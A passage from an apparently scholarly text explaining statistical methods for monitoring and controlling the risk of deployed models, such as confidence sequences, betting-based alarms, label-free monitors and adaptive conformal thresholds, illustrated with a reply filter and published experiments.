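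Another theorem limits how far risk can exceed the budgets in the long run. Suppose that at each step the controller is expected to remove at least a fraction a of the total squared excess over the budgets, while new disturbances add at most e. The expected squared excess then eventually settles at or below e/a. If a is 0.1 and e is 0.001, the limit is 0.01, which corresponds to a typical excess of 10 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The theorem applies to the model's risk ratings. If the model underrates a danger, the ratings can settle within budget while the true risk stays over budget.

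## Testing continuously whether the limit has been broken

A company that keeps labelling replies can also test whether the filter has already broken its limit. This is easier than bounding tomorrow's risk because the labels come from the period being tested, so the company doesn't have to assume anything about how fast the distribution changes. The difficulty is that the company wants to repeat the test every day for as long as the filter runs.

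### Why daily tests raise false alarms

Suppose the filter's risk stays at exactly 10%, the highest value the limit allows. Reviewers label 2,000 replies a month, or about 67 a day. If the company tests each day's replies for a risk above 10%, with a false-alarm rate of 5% per test, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%.

Pooling all the replies since launch makes the chance of a false alarm grow more slowly, because successive tests then share most of their data. But a second test after the sample has doubled still raises that chance from 5% to about 8%. The first 100 replies have very little effect on the result after 10,000, so the later test is almost a new chance of a false alarm, and so is a test after a million. Farran (2026) notes in *When Your Model Stops Working* that an ordinary test repeated on an endless stream will eventually raise a false alarm,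 even if the model is stable.

One repair is to give each test a share of the error probability δ. The company doesn't know how many tests it will run, so the shares have to form an infinite series that adds up to δ. It could halve the share with each test, or make the share of test number i proportional to 1/i². If it halves the share daily, Hoeffding's margin on the pooled replies never falls below about 7 points, however many replies it collects. Shares proportional to 1/i² do let the margin shrink. But *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2022) found in simulations that, at every sample size tried, the corrected bound was still looser than one designed for continuous use.

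Such corrections are stricter than necessary because they ignore the overlap between tests. The pooled data on day 31 are nearly the same as on day 30, so testing again adds little chance of error, but the correction is as large as it would be for new data. The monitor in *Available Guardrails*, which missed most of the small shifts, divided its error probability across 40 checks in this way.

### A lower bound that holds every day

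The alternative is a confidence sequence, a series of bounds, one for each time t, that are all correct together with probability at least 1 − δ. An ordinary 95% bound is correct with 95% probability on a day chosen in advance, whereas a 95% confidence sequence has at most a 5% chance of ever being wrong, so the company can look and stop whenever it likes.

Podkopaev and Ramdas use one to monitor the running risk, the average of the current risks since launch. Their procedure has three steps:

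1. Compute an upper bound U on the reference risk from the calibration set, with error probability δ/2.
2. After each new labelled case, compute a lower bound L_t on the running risk from a confidence sequence, also with error probability δ/2.
3. Sound the alarm when L_t > U + ε, where ε is an increase in risk that the company is willing to tolerate.

If the running risk never exceeds the reference risk by more than ε, an alarm can sound only if U is too low or L_t is too high at some point. The probabilities of these two errors add up to at most δ, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ.

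The filter failed on 100 of 2,000 replies, so with δ = 5% the exact binomial bound is U = 6.0%. Adding a tolerance of 4 points sets the alarm level at 10%. The company could also choose 10% directly, without using the calibration set.

Some of the tightest confidence sequences assume that every case has the same expected loss, which may not hold when the distribution drifts. Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore use an empirical Bernstein lower bound, which requires independent cases but lets their distributions change in any way. Its margin depends on how far each loss falls from the average of the earlier ones, so the margin is narrower for a filter that rarely fails than for one that fails half the time.

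They tested the procedure on an image classifier that returns a set of possible labels. They had used Bates and colleagues' method to calibrate the classifier to miss the true label at most 10% of the time, with 95% confidence. They then added three levels of artificial fog to the images and tolerated a 5-point increase in the miss rate. Only the thickest fog consistently set off the alarm. In another test, on handwritten digits, moving the digit within the picture did the most damage, though a human reader would arguably notice that change least. The monitor tracks losses, so nobody has to guess which changes are dangerous.

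MAPIE, the standard software library for risk control, now includes this monitor. In its worked example, *Detect harmful shifts with RiskMonitoring*, the upper bound on the reference risk is 8.0% and the alarm level is 13.0%. On streams of 800 labelled cases, the monitor raises no alarm when nothing changes, raises one shortly after an abrupt change halfway through, and takes longer to detect a slow drift. These are single runs, so they illustrate the method but don't measure its false-alarm rate.

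The main drawback of the running risk is that it averages over all past replies, so it reacts more slowly to a change the longer the filter has been in use. Suppose the filter's risk jumps from 5% to 30%. If this happens one month after launch, when the company has labelled 2,000 replies, the running risk passes 10% after another 500 replies. If it happens after a year, the running risk needs another 6,000 replies, or three months of labelling, to pass 10%, and the lower bound takes longer still. During those three months, users receive harmful replies at three times the permitted rate.

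### Betting against the filter

Timans and colleagues test the current risk instead. Their method imagines a gambler who bets that the filter will fail. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1, and after each labelled case the wealth is multiplied by

1 + b · (loss − α)

where b is the size of the bet, between 0 and 1/α. The gambler has to choose b before seeing the loss, but may use all earlier losses to do so. The alarm sounds when the wealth reaches 1/δ.

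In their experiments, Timans and colleagues set both α and δ to 10%, so the alarm sounds at a wealth of 10. With b = 2.22, a failure triples the gambler's wealth and a success reduces it by 22%. If the filter's risk is exactly 10%, the average multiplier is

0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 0.78 = 1

so the game is fair. At a lower risk the gambler loses on average, and at a higher risk the gambler gains.

The false-alarm guarantee follows from Ville's inequality. If the game is fair or unfavorable, no strategy can raise the gambler's expected final wealth above the initial 1. A gambler who stops on reaching 10 therefore has at most a 10% chance of getting there, because a higher chance would push the expected final wealth above 1. In the same way, if the current risk never exceeds α, the chance that the alarm ever sounds is at most δ, even if the company checks after every case for years.

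The cases don't have to be independent, because the guarantee concerns the expected loss on each case given everything that came before. The proof requires only that the loss be between 0 and 1, so the distribution can change in any way.

An alarm means that the current risk has exceeded the limit at some time since monitoring began, though it may no longer exceed it. If a trick for getting past the filter spread on Monday and the company blocked it on Tuesday, the gambler might still be rich enough on Wednesday for one unlucky failure to set off the alarm.

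Whether an alarm is false also depends on which risk the limit applies to. In the earlier example, where the risk rises from 5% to 15% after 80 days, an alarm on day 100 is correct for the current risk but false for the running risk, which is still 7%.

### How long detection takes

When the filter's risk is constant, the logarithm of the gambler's wealth grows at a steady average rate. At a risk of 30% and b = 2.22, the rate per case is

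0.3 × ln 3 + 0.7 × ln 0.78 = 0.154

The logarithm has to reach ln 10 = 2.30, which takes about 15 cases. No other fixed bet is faster at this risk. In general, the best fixed bet against a risk p is (p − α) / (α(1 − α)).

The wait is much longer when the risk is only slightly above the limit. It is also longer if the filter performed well beforehand, because the gambler loses money during that period and has to win it back. The table shows both effects, using the best bet for each risk.

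| Risk after the change | Labelled cases to detect it, starting at a wealth of 1 | Extra cases if 200 cases at 5% risk came first |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 15 | 240 |
| 20% | 52 | 350 |
| 15% | 190 | 560 |
| 11% | 4,300 | 2,200 |

At 67 labels a day, the company would detect a risk of 30% within hours if the gambler's wealth were still 1. After three days of good performance, detecting the same risk would take almost four days longer. A risk of 11% would take about two months to detect even if the wealth were still 1. Timans and colleagues derive an approximate bound of the same form, in which the delay grows with the length of the good period and shrinks as the bet and the size of the violation increase.

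A fixed bet also has to suit the size of the violation. With b = 2.22, the logarithm of the wealth falls on average whenever the risk is below 18.6%. If the filter's risk stayed at 15% indefinitely, the alarm would probably never sound, even starting from a wealth of 1. The bet best suited to a risk of 11% would eventually detect any constant risk above about 10.5%, but it would take about 110 cases to detect a risk of 30%.

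### Bets that adapt

The gambler doesn't know the size of a future violation, so Timans and colleagues let the bet depend on past losses. If m is the average of the earlier losses and v their variance, the bet is

b = (m − α) / (v + (m − α)²)

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1/(2α). While the observed failure rate is below the limit, the bet is zero and the gambler loses nothing. Once the rate is above it, the bet grows with the apparent size of the violation. The formula approximates the bet that makes wealth grow fastest, and for the filter it is rather cautious. When m is 30%, the formula gives b = 0.8, and detection would take about 22 cases instead of 15.

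This solves the problem of lost wealth, but without further changes, a test of the current risk can still be as slow as a test of the running risk. If m is the average since launch, the gambler starts to bet only after that average has passed 10%. In the example where the risk jumps to 30% after a year, that happens 6,000 labelled replies after the jump.

Timans and colleagues therefore also compute m and v from a window of recent cases. With a window of 50, a jump from 5% to 30% brings m above the limit after about 10 cases on average. They warn that a window makes the monitor more sensitive to chance and can cause more false alarms. The guarantee still holds if the company uses the window only to choose the bet, because the bet depends only on the past. If the company also recalculates the wealth from the window alone, the gambler starts over at every step, and the proof no longer applies.

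The test can be restarted under a different guarantee. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a classical construction that starts a new test at every case and raises an alarm as soon as any test does. The average time to a false alarm is then at least 1/δ cases. At δ = 10% this guarantees an average of only 10 cases, so the company would need a much smaller δ. To allow one false alarm per 10,000 labelled replies on average, or one in five months, each test would have to reach a wealth of 10,000 before raising an alarm. Detecting a jump to 30% would then take about 60 cases, however long the filter had performed well before. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) uses restarts of this kind to monitor credit-risk models.

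### Outliers, satellite images and turbines

Timans and colleagues compared their test with simpler monitors on three streams, with 50 repetitions each:

- An image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs of ten kinds of object, received a growing share of house numbers from another collection, SVHN. Its task was to flag these outliers. Both missed outliers and wrongly flagged photographs counted as failures.
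- A classifier of buildings and land use, trained on satellite images from 2002 to 2012, returned sets of possible labels for images from the following five years. A set without the true label counted as a failure.
- A model predicted the wear of a ship's gas turbine from sensor readings. The researchers had trained it on an early, healthy state, and it failed whenever the true value lay outside its interval.

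A range of decision thresholds was monitored in parallel on each stream. The table shows the average number of steps from when a threshold's true risk passed 10% to when the alarm sounded, with one labelled case per step. The last two columns are for a monitor with no guarantee, which raises an alarm as soon as the failure rate in the last 50 cases exceeds 10%.

| Stream | Betting, no window | Betting, window of 50 | Plain failure rate, window of 50 | Thresholds for which the plain rate gave false alarms in over 10% of runs |
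|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with SVHN outliers | 563 | 349 | 77 | 71% |
| Satellite images | 262 | 239 | 101 | 6% |
| Naval turbine | 1,416 | 394 | 146 | 9% |

The betting test raised no false alarms in any of these settings or on a stream with no shift. For a single threshold, 50 runs without a false alarm are compatible with a true rate of up to 5.8%, which is consistent with the 10% guarantee and suggests that the test is conservative. Tracking the plain failure rate gave faster alarms on average, but part of this advantage is an artefact, because alarms raised too early count as negative delays and lower the average.

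Without a window, the betting test was only slightly slower on the turbine than a plain average of all losses since the start, which took 1,373 steps. This may be because the long healthy period kept both averages down. The delays also varied widely. On the satellite images, their standard deviation across thresholds and runs was larger than the average delay.

On a fourth stream, every image was an outlier from early on, and the average delay was 91 steps, mostly because the monitors were set up not to test during the first 100 steps. Collecting more labels per step shortened the delays. With 50 labels per step, the delay on the first stream fell from 349 steps to 131, but this used 6,550 labels instead of 349, so it would not help a company with a fixed budget for reviewers.

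Timans and colleagues suggest using the number of thresholds that have not yet set off an alarm to gauge how far the stream has shifted. On all three streams this number fell towards zero, at which point the model needs an update. But the guarantee applies to each threshold separately, so it doesn't cover a company that keeps switching to whichever threshold currently looks best.

### Why silence certifies nothing

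The same game can produce certificates if the distribution is fixed. The company then reverses the bet, so that the gambler's wealth is multiplied by

1 + b · (α − loss)

and grows when the filter succeeds. The hypothesis under test is now that the filter is unsafe, with a risk above α. If it is unsafe, the gambler reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ. So when the wealth does reach 1/δ, the company can certify the filter, and the chance of a false certificate is at most δ. Timans and colleagues report that Xu and colleagues used this idea in 2024 to extend risk-controlling prediction sets to streams of data.

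Suppose a filter has a true risk of 5%, the limit is 10% and δ = 5%. With the best fixed bet, each failure halves the gambler's wealth and each success increases it by 5.6%. The wealth reaches 20 after about 180 labelled replies on average, far fewer than the 2,000 in the calibration set. The company doesn't have to choose the sample size in advance, and it never has to repeat the test, because a risk that cannot change stays below the limit.

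When the shift is unknown, this reversal fails because past labels can't show that the risk will stay within the limit. The company can only test the opposite hypothesis, that the filter has been safe throughout, by looking for evidence against it.

| | Fixed distribution | Unknown shift |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis under test | The filter is unsafe | The filter has been safe at every step |
| The gambler's wealth grows when | the filter succeeds | the filter fails |
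| Meaning of a wealth of 1/δ | The filter is safe from now on | The filter has broken the limit at some point |
| Error that δ limits | A false certificate | A false alarm |
| Meaning of a lower wealth | No certificate yet | No alarm yet |

In the column for unknown shift, δ limits the chance of a false alarm but not the chance of missing a violation, so a monitor that never sounds an alarm satisfies the guarantee. On the first day of monitoring, no threshold has set off an alarm yet, even one that lets every reply through.

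Timans and colleagues argue that if the bets are small enough and the risk exceeds the limit at all but finitely many steps, their test will eventually detect the violation with probability 1. This guarantee doesn't bound the detection time, and the filter at 11% shows how long detection may take.

Silence does provide some evidence against large violations in the past. Suppose the gambler's wealth is 1 when the filter's risk rises to 30%. If the bet is tuned to 30%, the alarm sounds within 200 labelled replies with probability above 99%. If it stays silent, the company can reasonably conclude that the risk was not 30% throughout that period. It can conclude very little about a risk of 11%, and nothing about a trick that appeared after the last labelled reply.

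### Monitors that need no labels

All of these tests require reviewers to judge a steady supply of replies. A bank predicting whether borrowers will repay may wait years for labels. Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, replace the missing labels with a second model that predicts the size of the first model's error from the input alone. These predictions are often poor, but the researchers argue that the second model only has to separate large errors from small ones. They use labelled data to choose a cut-off that does this reasonably well, then monitor how often predictions for new cases exceed it.

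Suppose the second model flags 160 of the 2,000 calibration replies (8%) as likely failures, and half of these really are failures. Mistaken flags therefore make up 4% of all replies. Some months later the model flags 18% of replies. If mistaken flags still make up no more than 4% of all replies, at least 14% of replies must be failures.

The false-alarm guarantee depends on that condition, which formally requires that mistaken flags be, on average, no more common in use than in the calibration data. If traffic moves to a harmless topic that the second model tends to flag, flags become more common without more failures, which may cause a false alarm. The company can't check the condition without labels. Amoukou and colleagues found only small violations in realistic settings, though they don't claim that the condition always holds exactly.

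The guarantee also doesn't cover missed shifts. For example, after the painkiller finding, the second model flags the same share of replies as before, so the condition holds but no alarm sounds.

In an experiment on US census data, Amoukou and colleagues trained a model on each state's 2014 data to predict whether a person's income exceeds $50,000, then applied it to all the other states and to later years. Their monitor detected 48% of the shifts that made the model worse, and 1.9% of its alarms were false. A simpler version, which treats predicted errors as real ones, detected 1% of these shifts.

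On four datasets with artificial shifts, the monitor detected 83% of harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. The simpler version detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. This comparison is less clear because each version was judged by what the same method would have detected with true labels, so the two versions had different sets of harmful shifts to find. The experiments also used a lower bound that Podkopaev and Ramdas do not consider valid for a running average under drift, so they match the theorem only loosely.

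### A few labels and a model as judge

A small number of true labels removes the need for an untestable condition. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses a second model to label many cases and human labels to correct that model's mistakes.

Suppose a language model judges 1,500 replies and finds that the filter failed on 9% of them. Reviewers judge another 100 replies and find 12 failures, while the language model finds only 8 of these and no others. It therefore seems to underestimate the risk by 4 points, and the corrected estimate is

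9% + (12% − 8%) = 13%

The correction makes the estimate right on average, whatever the quality of the language model, as long as both groups of replies come from the same distribution. If reviewers looked only at replies that users had complained about, the correction would be wrong.

Combining the reviewers' labels with the language model's judgments reduces the standard error from 3.2 points to about 2.1. If the language model judged at random, however, including its judgments would make the estimate noisier. Zhang and colleagues therefore keep adjusting the weight on these judgments based on their past agreement with the true labels. The weight for each step uses only earlier data, so the false-alarm guarantee of Podkopaev and Ramdas still holds.

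They tested this on a small language model that answered multiple-choice questions. Each step provided one true label and 15 unlabelled cases. The questions were harder from step 200 onwards, and the model's running risk passed the alarm level at step 280.

| Source of the extra labels | Average step of the alarm | Delay after the limit was passed |
|---|---|---|
| None (true labels only) | about 530 | about 250 |
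| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the weakest judge | 509 | 229 |
| GPT-4.1, the strongest judge | 450 | 170 |

With the strongest judge, the delay fell by about a third, although there were 15 times as many machine labels as human ones. In a test on images with increasing noise, the true risk passed the alarm level at step 600. The alarm sounded at about step 760 with the combined labels and at about step 800 with true labels alone. With no true labels, the alarm did not sound during the experiment.

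These experiments allowed a false-alarm probability of 25%, which is lenient for a system where an alarm leads to retraining. Allowing a lower probability would lengthen all the delays. The method also monitors the running risk, so old data continue to affect the test for a long time.

### Alarms for harmless changes

Other monitors test whether the distribution has changed at all. A conformal test martingale gives each new case a strangeness score and ranks it among all the cases so far. If the data are exchangeable, the new case is equally likely to take any rank. A gambler can bet that new cases will rank in the strangest half, for example with a bet that multiplies the wealth by 1.5 when they do and by 0.5 when they don't. Such a bet is fair as long as the data are exchangeable, so Ville's inequality again limits the chance of a false alarm to δ.

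Here, an alarm is false only if the data are still exchangeable. If hard requests became rarer, the filter's risk would fall, but an alarm would be correct because the data would no longer be exchangeable. In 2021, Vovk and colleagues proposed retraining a model after such an alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas object that many shifts are harmless, and that unnecessary alarms cause delay and expense. They add that the result depends heavily on the choice of score. A score that includes the reviewers' verdicts can reveal the painkiller finding, which a score computed from the replies alone would miss.

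WATCH, a monitor that Prinster and colleagues introduced in 2025, reweights cases to allow for covariate shift. If the weights are right, it can adjust to a change in the mix of requests without raising an alarm, and still raise one if the verdicts change.

A test of exchangeability can also raise an alarm when the distribution hasn't changed but the cases depend on each other, as replies in the same conversation do. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) examines this in systems that keep adapting to new data while in use. Their successive forecast errors can depend on each other, and adapting can strengthen that dependence, so the monitor's scores may not be exchangeable even when the distribution stays the same.

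Calibration monitors check a narrower property, whether a model's stated probabilities match what happens. Farran's monitor checks this continuously and estimates when the change began. In tests on a standard simulated benchmark, it detected changes about as often as the strongest competitors, but took much longer when the drift was local. *Which Loans, Not How Many* checks whether a credit model's scores still separate good borrowers from bad ones as strongly as they should, and deliberately ignores changes in the overall number of defaults. A lender that has promised to keep total losses below a limit would need a separate monitor for those losses.

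## Adjusting the decision threshold as errors arrive

A monitor can raise an alarm, but it doesn't change the filter. The company could instead adjust the filter after every verdict, making it much stricter after a failure and slightly laxer after a success. With the right ratio of these adjustments, the average failure rate stays near or below the risk limit, however the traffic changes.

Gibbs and Candès (2021) proposed such a rule for conformal prediction in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*. In that setting, an error is a prediction set that does not contain the true answer. The rule can be applied to the filter with one change.

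### Five steps by hand

The rule steers a single number, the level. This is the failure rate that the filter would have if traffic still looked like the calibration set. At a level of 10%, the company uses the threshold that gives 200 failures in the 2,000 calibration replies. At 5%, it uses the stricter one that gives 100. After each labelled case,

new level = old level + γ · (α − error)

where the error is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, and γ is a step size. Gibbs and Candès used γ = 0.005 in their experiments. With α = 10%, a failure then lowers the level by 0.45 points and a success raises it by 0.05.

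| Case | Level | Failures this allows in the calibration set | Result | Change in level (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.00% | 200 | failure | −0.45 |
| 2 | 9.55% | 191 | success | +0.05 |
| 3 | 9.60% | 192 | success | +0.05 |
| 4 | 9.65% | 193 | failure | −0.45 |
| 5 | 9.20% | 184 | success | +0.05 |

The sixth case gets a level of 9.25%. One failure offsets the effect of nine successes, so the level stays the same only if one case in ten is a failure.

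### Summing the updates

Let a_1 be the starting level and a_end the level after T cases. Adding up all the changes gives

a_end = a_1 + γ · (αT − number of errors)

and therefore

(average error) − α = (a_1 − a_end) / (γT)

The level can't move far. Below 0, a prediction set contains every possible answer, so no error can occur and the next change is upwards. A single error lowers the level by less than γ, so it never falls below −γ. Above 1, the set is empty and always misses, so by the same reasoning the level never exceeds 1 + γ. The gap between the average error and the target is therefore at most

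(max(a_1, 1 − a_1) + γ) / (γT)

With a step size of 0.005 and a starting level of 0.1, this is 0.905/(0.005T), which is 0.18 after 1,000 cases and 0.018 after 10,000. These figures apply when the system makes too few errors, which is harmless. When it makes too many, the level can fall only from 0.1 to −0.005, so the error rate exceeds its target by at most 2.1 percentage points after 1,000 cases and 0.21 after 10,000.

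The proof uses no probability and holds for every sequence of cases, even one an adversary chooses, so the guarantee has no δ. This doesn't conflict with the argument from two histories, because the bound covers an average over past cases, not the risk of the next one.

Only the upper half of the proof works for the filter, because a filter that lets everything through doesn't fail on harmless replies, whereas an empty prediction set always misses. During a long run of harmless traffic, the level would keep rising, and a later wave of abuse could cause many failures before the filter became strict again. The company can prevent this by capping the level. If 400 of the 2,000 calibration replies were harmful, a level of 20% already lets every reply through, so the company loses nothing by setting the cap there. The upper half of the proof still holds, because a cap can only make the level lower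 than the formula would.

### How fast the rule reacts

The same sum shows how many failures an adjustment takes. Each failure in excess of the target lowers the level by γ, or half a percentage point. Suppose a new trick triples the filter's failure rate at every threshold. To bring the risk from 30% back to 10%, the level must fall from 10% to 3.3%, which takes about 13 excess failures among the labelled replies. At 67 labels a day, the risk falls to about 11% after three days.

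A larger step size γ would let the level adapt faster but make it fluctuate more. Gibbs and Candès derive an error bound that is smallest when γ is proportional to the square root of the change in the ideal level from one case to the next, but nobody knows that change in advance. They chose γ = 0.005 because it kept the level fairly stable while still letting it adapt.

Gibbs and Candès tested the rule on daily stock-market volatility, with intervals meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. The underlying forecasting model was refitted to the latest 1,250 trading days, so even the non-adaptive version used recent data. Its intervals still missed the true value far too often at times, for example on Fannie Mae shares during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive rule's coverage over two-year windows varied no more than it would if errors were independent and occurred 10% of the time.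 The main comparison used four stocks on which the non-adaptive version clearly failed, but Gibbs and Candès report that the adaptive rule performed well on all twelve they examined.

### Graded losses

Feldman, Ringel and colleagues (2022), in *Achieving Risk Control in Online Learning Settings*, extended the rule to losses other than 0 and 1. Their method, rolling risk control, adjusts the threshold directly:

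new λ = old λ + γ · (loss − α)

If a rude reply has a loss of 0.2 and a dangerous one a loss of 1, the dangerous one tightens the filter nine times as much. The theorem requires a bounded loss, a fixed step size and two extreme settings. Above some λ = M, the loss must be below α on every case, and below some λ = m it must be above α on every case. The gap between the average loss and α is then at most

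((M − m)/γ + 4B) / T

where B is the largest absolute value of the loss. With λ between 0 and 1, γ = 0.005 and B = 1, this is 2 points after 10,000 cases.

The rule assumes that more caution lowers the loss, which Timans and colleagues point out isn't always true. If blocking a harmless reply also counts as a failure, a filter that blocks everything fails on the 80% of replies that are harmless. If λ ever gets high enough to block everything, these failures push it higher still, and the filter never recovers. The proof uses only the loss at the two extreme settings, so it still holds if the loss rises and falls between them. But a rule that tightens the filter when it should loosen it can spend much of its time at an extreme.

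### What an average can hide

Suppose reviewers label only one reply a day. The filter's risk is 8% for 900 days and 28% for the next 100, so the average is

(900 × 8% + 100 × 28%) / 1,000 = 10%

which is exactly the target. The adaptive rule allows this history. At the expected failure rates, the level climbs from 10% to 19% during the good period and falls back to 10% during the bad one. Yet for 100 days users receive harmful replies at 2.8 times the permitted rate. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) accordingly calls coverage on average over the stream a weaker guarantee.

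Collecting labels faster shortens the periods in which the failure rate can stay high. With a cap at 20%, the level can't fall by more than 20.5 points over any stretch of cases, so no stretch can contain more than 41 excess failures. At 67 labels a day, 100 days produce 6,700 labels, and the failure rate among them can't exceed 10.6%. For a single day, the same calculation gives a limit of 71%.

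Average coverage can also meet its target while failures are concentrated in one kind of case. Feldman and colleagues predicted the distance to every point in video frames from a car's camera, with intervals meant to contain the true distance for 80% of pixels. Average coverage was 80.0%, but in 17% of frames the intervals covered no more than 60% of the pixels at the centre of the image, where a driver would look first. The researchers then added a separate loss for these central failures, with a limit of 10% of frames, and used the more cautious of the two settings each time. Central failures fell to 9.9% of frames. Overall coverage rose to 85.6%, above the 80% target, because the intervals had to be wider.

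They treated clusters of errors in a similar way. On five time series, intervals with the correct average coverage still missed several times in a row more often than they would have if the errors were independent. When they used the length of the current run of misses as the loss, these runs fell to the level expected by chance.

The most damaging objection is that the rule can meet its target without learning anything useful. With a step size of γ = 2, one failure lowers the filter's level from 10% to −170%. The filter then blocks the next nine replies, and each raises the level by 20 points until it is back at 10%. If the tenth reply is harmful and gets through, the cycle repeats. The failure rate is then exactly 10%, even though the filter blocked nine replies out of ten and every reply it let through was harmful. A larger step size even tightens the guarantee, because γ is in the denominator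 of the bound.

In *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*, Gibbs and Candès (2022) credit a version of this objection to Bastani and colleagues and report evidence that their own improved method doesn't behave this way.

### Several step sizes, and steps that shrink

The improved method runs several copies of the adaptive rule at once, each with its own step size. Once the true answer is known, the method finds the highest level at which the prediction set would still have contained it. Each copy's penalty is the difference between its own level and this one, multiplied by 0.9 if the copy's level was higher and by 0.1 if it was lower. The method chooses a copy at random for each case, favouring those with low penalties.

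It also returns a small share of the weight to every copy at each step, so a copy with a large step size still has enough weight after a long stable period to take over quickly when the distribution changes. Gibbs and Candès found that an earlier method by Zaffran and colleagues, which gives old and recent penalties similar importance, can be slow to switch.

Their method is guaranteed to have low regret in every time interval of a chosen width, meaning that its total penalty there isn't much higher than that of a good choice of levels made in hindsight. SAOCP, which Bhatnagar and colleagues introduced in 2023, is designed for low regret over intervals of all lengths at once. These results address the example with 100 bad days much better than a long-run average does. But the resulting bound on coverage within an interval depends on how fast the ideal level changes, which the user doesn't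 know.

Another drawback of a constant step size is that the filter's level keeps reacting to chance even when the distribution doesn't change. With γ = 0.005, the level varies around 10% with a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, however long the filter runs. Steps that shrink over time solve this. Robbins and Monro showed in 1951 that such a rule settles on the right level under a fixed distribution if the steps add up to infinity and their squares have a finite sum. Steps of 0.2/t^0.6 satisfy both conditions.

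However, shrinking the steps makes the threshold respond more slowly to late changes. After 10,000 cases, the step size would be 0.0008, and adapting to the trick that triples the failure rate would take about 84 excess failures instead of 13. A company that expects drift should keep the steps from shrinking too far.

### Late labels and withheld answers

All of these rules need the verdict on one case before they can adjust for the next. This suits stock volatility, which is known the following day. If verdicts arrive d cases late, the filter can keep failing at its old setting until they arrive, which adds at most d failures to the bound. With a delay of 500 labelled cases, the permitted excess after 10,000 cases rises from 0.21 to 5.2 percentage points.

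The guarantee also covers only labelled cases. If reviewers label mainly cases that drew complaints, the rule will hold the failure rate among those cases near 10% and make the filter far too strict for the rest.

The adaptive rule can always meet its target because it can always fall back on a response that can't be wrong. A prediction set can include every possible answer, and the filter can block every reply, but both are useless to the person who asked. Blocked replies also lower the measured failure rate, as stopped runs did for the tool-using agents, so the company may prefer to limit the share of harmful replies among those that users see.

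### Conformal Selective Acting

Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Conformal Selective Acting*, control this share, which they call the selective risk. Their main example is a hospital that runs its own language model to answer clinical questions and retrains it weekly. Under a contract, at most 5% of released answers may fail an automatic check, such as one on a drug's dosage. The hospital wants this limit to hold throughout the year, not just on average.

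The model answers each question five times, and the share of answers that agree is the confidence score. The system releases the majority answer if the score passes a threshold and otherwise withholds it. The system chooses among fifteen candidate thresholds, each with its own gambler, who bets that the threshold is safe. Each gambler uses the same bet that certifies a filter under a fixed distribution, but bets only on answers that its threshold would have released.

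The algorithm divides δ by twice the number of thresholds, so with δ = 10% a threshold is certified when its wealth reaches 300. The system uses the least strict certified threshold and releases nothing until one is certified.

With a limit of 10%, a threshold whose released answers fail 5% of the time needs about 340 released answers to reach 300, and one whose answers fail 8% of the time needs about 2,400. Khosravi and Huo prove that the expected waiting time grows with the inverse square of the safety margin, and that no valid test can shorten it by more than a constant factor.

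### The theorem and its drift allowance

Let N be the number of answers released so far. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the failure rate among them is at all times at most

α + ν + c_1 · √(K/N) + c_2 · K/N

where K = ln(1/δ) + ln ln(eN + e), c_1 and c_2 are constants, and ν is the average drift allowance over the released answers. With δ = 10%, the theorem therefore holds with 80% probability.

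Khosravi and Huo give no values for the constants. For comparison, Hoeffding's margin at a single moment is 3.4 points after 1,000 released answers and 15 points after 50, and a bound that holds at every moment is normally wider. Their bound is also loose at the start, although they criticise long-run averages for tolerating a burst of early failures.

The proof rests on these conditions:

- The system fixes the model and its scores before it sees the verdict on the next answer. Retraining may use only past verdicts.
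- A laxer threshold releases everything that a stricter one would, and its released answers fail at least as often.
- Within each period between restarts, the laxest safe threshold never becomes stricter, so a threshold that is safe now stays safe.
- The drift allowance is at least as large as the actual drift on safe cases.

The hospital can arrange the first condition, and careful calibration of the scores helps with the second. The other two are assumptions about the future that past verdicts can't confirm. The theorem requires the user to rule out or quantify harmful drift, but it doesn't require exchangeability.

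The basic version never withdraws a certificate. If a new kind of question raised the failure rate at the certified threshold to 60%, adaptive conformal inference would tighten its threshold within days, while this system would keep releasing answers. A second version discards all certificates on a schedule and then needs roughly 100 to 400 cases to issue new ones.

Khosravi and Huo recommend starting with a drift allowance of zero and report that zero was enough in their live tests. But in one test, on mathematics problems, the estimated safe threshold became stricter at three of the seven transitions between rounds, contrary to the stability condition. Each estimate used only 100 problems, so chance may explain some of these changes.

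### How it compares with the adaptive rules

In four other live tests, language models answered questions in batches of 100 and trained between batches on their own answers that had passed the check. Khosravi and Huo compared their method with adaptive conformal inference in 20 repetitions of each test.

| Test and limit | Selective Acting: released | Selective Acting: failures among released | Adaptive rule: released | Adaptive rule: failures among released | Adaptive rule: released failures as a share of all questions |
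|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (medicine), 25% | 52.0% | 19.8% | 91.4% | 26.0% | 23.8% |
| HEAD-QA (health care), 30% | 90.9% | 27.2% | 99.9% | 28.4% | 28.4% |
| ARC-Challenge (science), 15% | 64.7% | 10.1% | 90.7% | 15.6% | 14.1% |
| CaseHOLD (law), 35% | 59.7% | 28.5% | 93.0% | 36.1% | 33.6% |

Conformal Selective Acting never exceeded the limit in these tests. The adaptive rule exceeded it in all 20 repetitions of every test except HEAD-QA, where even releasing every answer gave a final failure rate of 28.5%.

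The last column multiplies the two before it to give the failure rate across all questions, including those the system declines to answer. The adaptive rule's guarantee applies to this rate, and the rule stayed within the limit in all four tests. The comparison therefore mainly reflects which cases each guarantee covers. On MedQA, the system had to withhold nearly half of its answers to limit failures among those it released.

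The tests provide less evidence about drift. Khosravi and Huo lengthened each live stream with shuffled passes over the same questions, which mixes early and late cases. In a larger set of tests on eight collections of questions, each stream was 30 shuffled passes over the same items. The method had no violations in 480 such streams, but their distribution did not change over time. They also ignored the first 500 released answers when they counted violations, although the hospital would care about those too.

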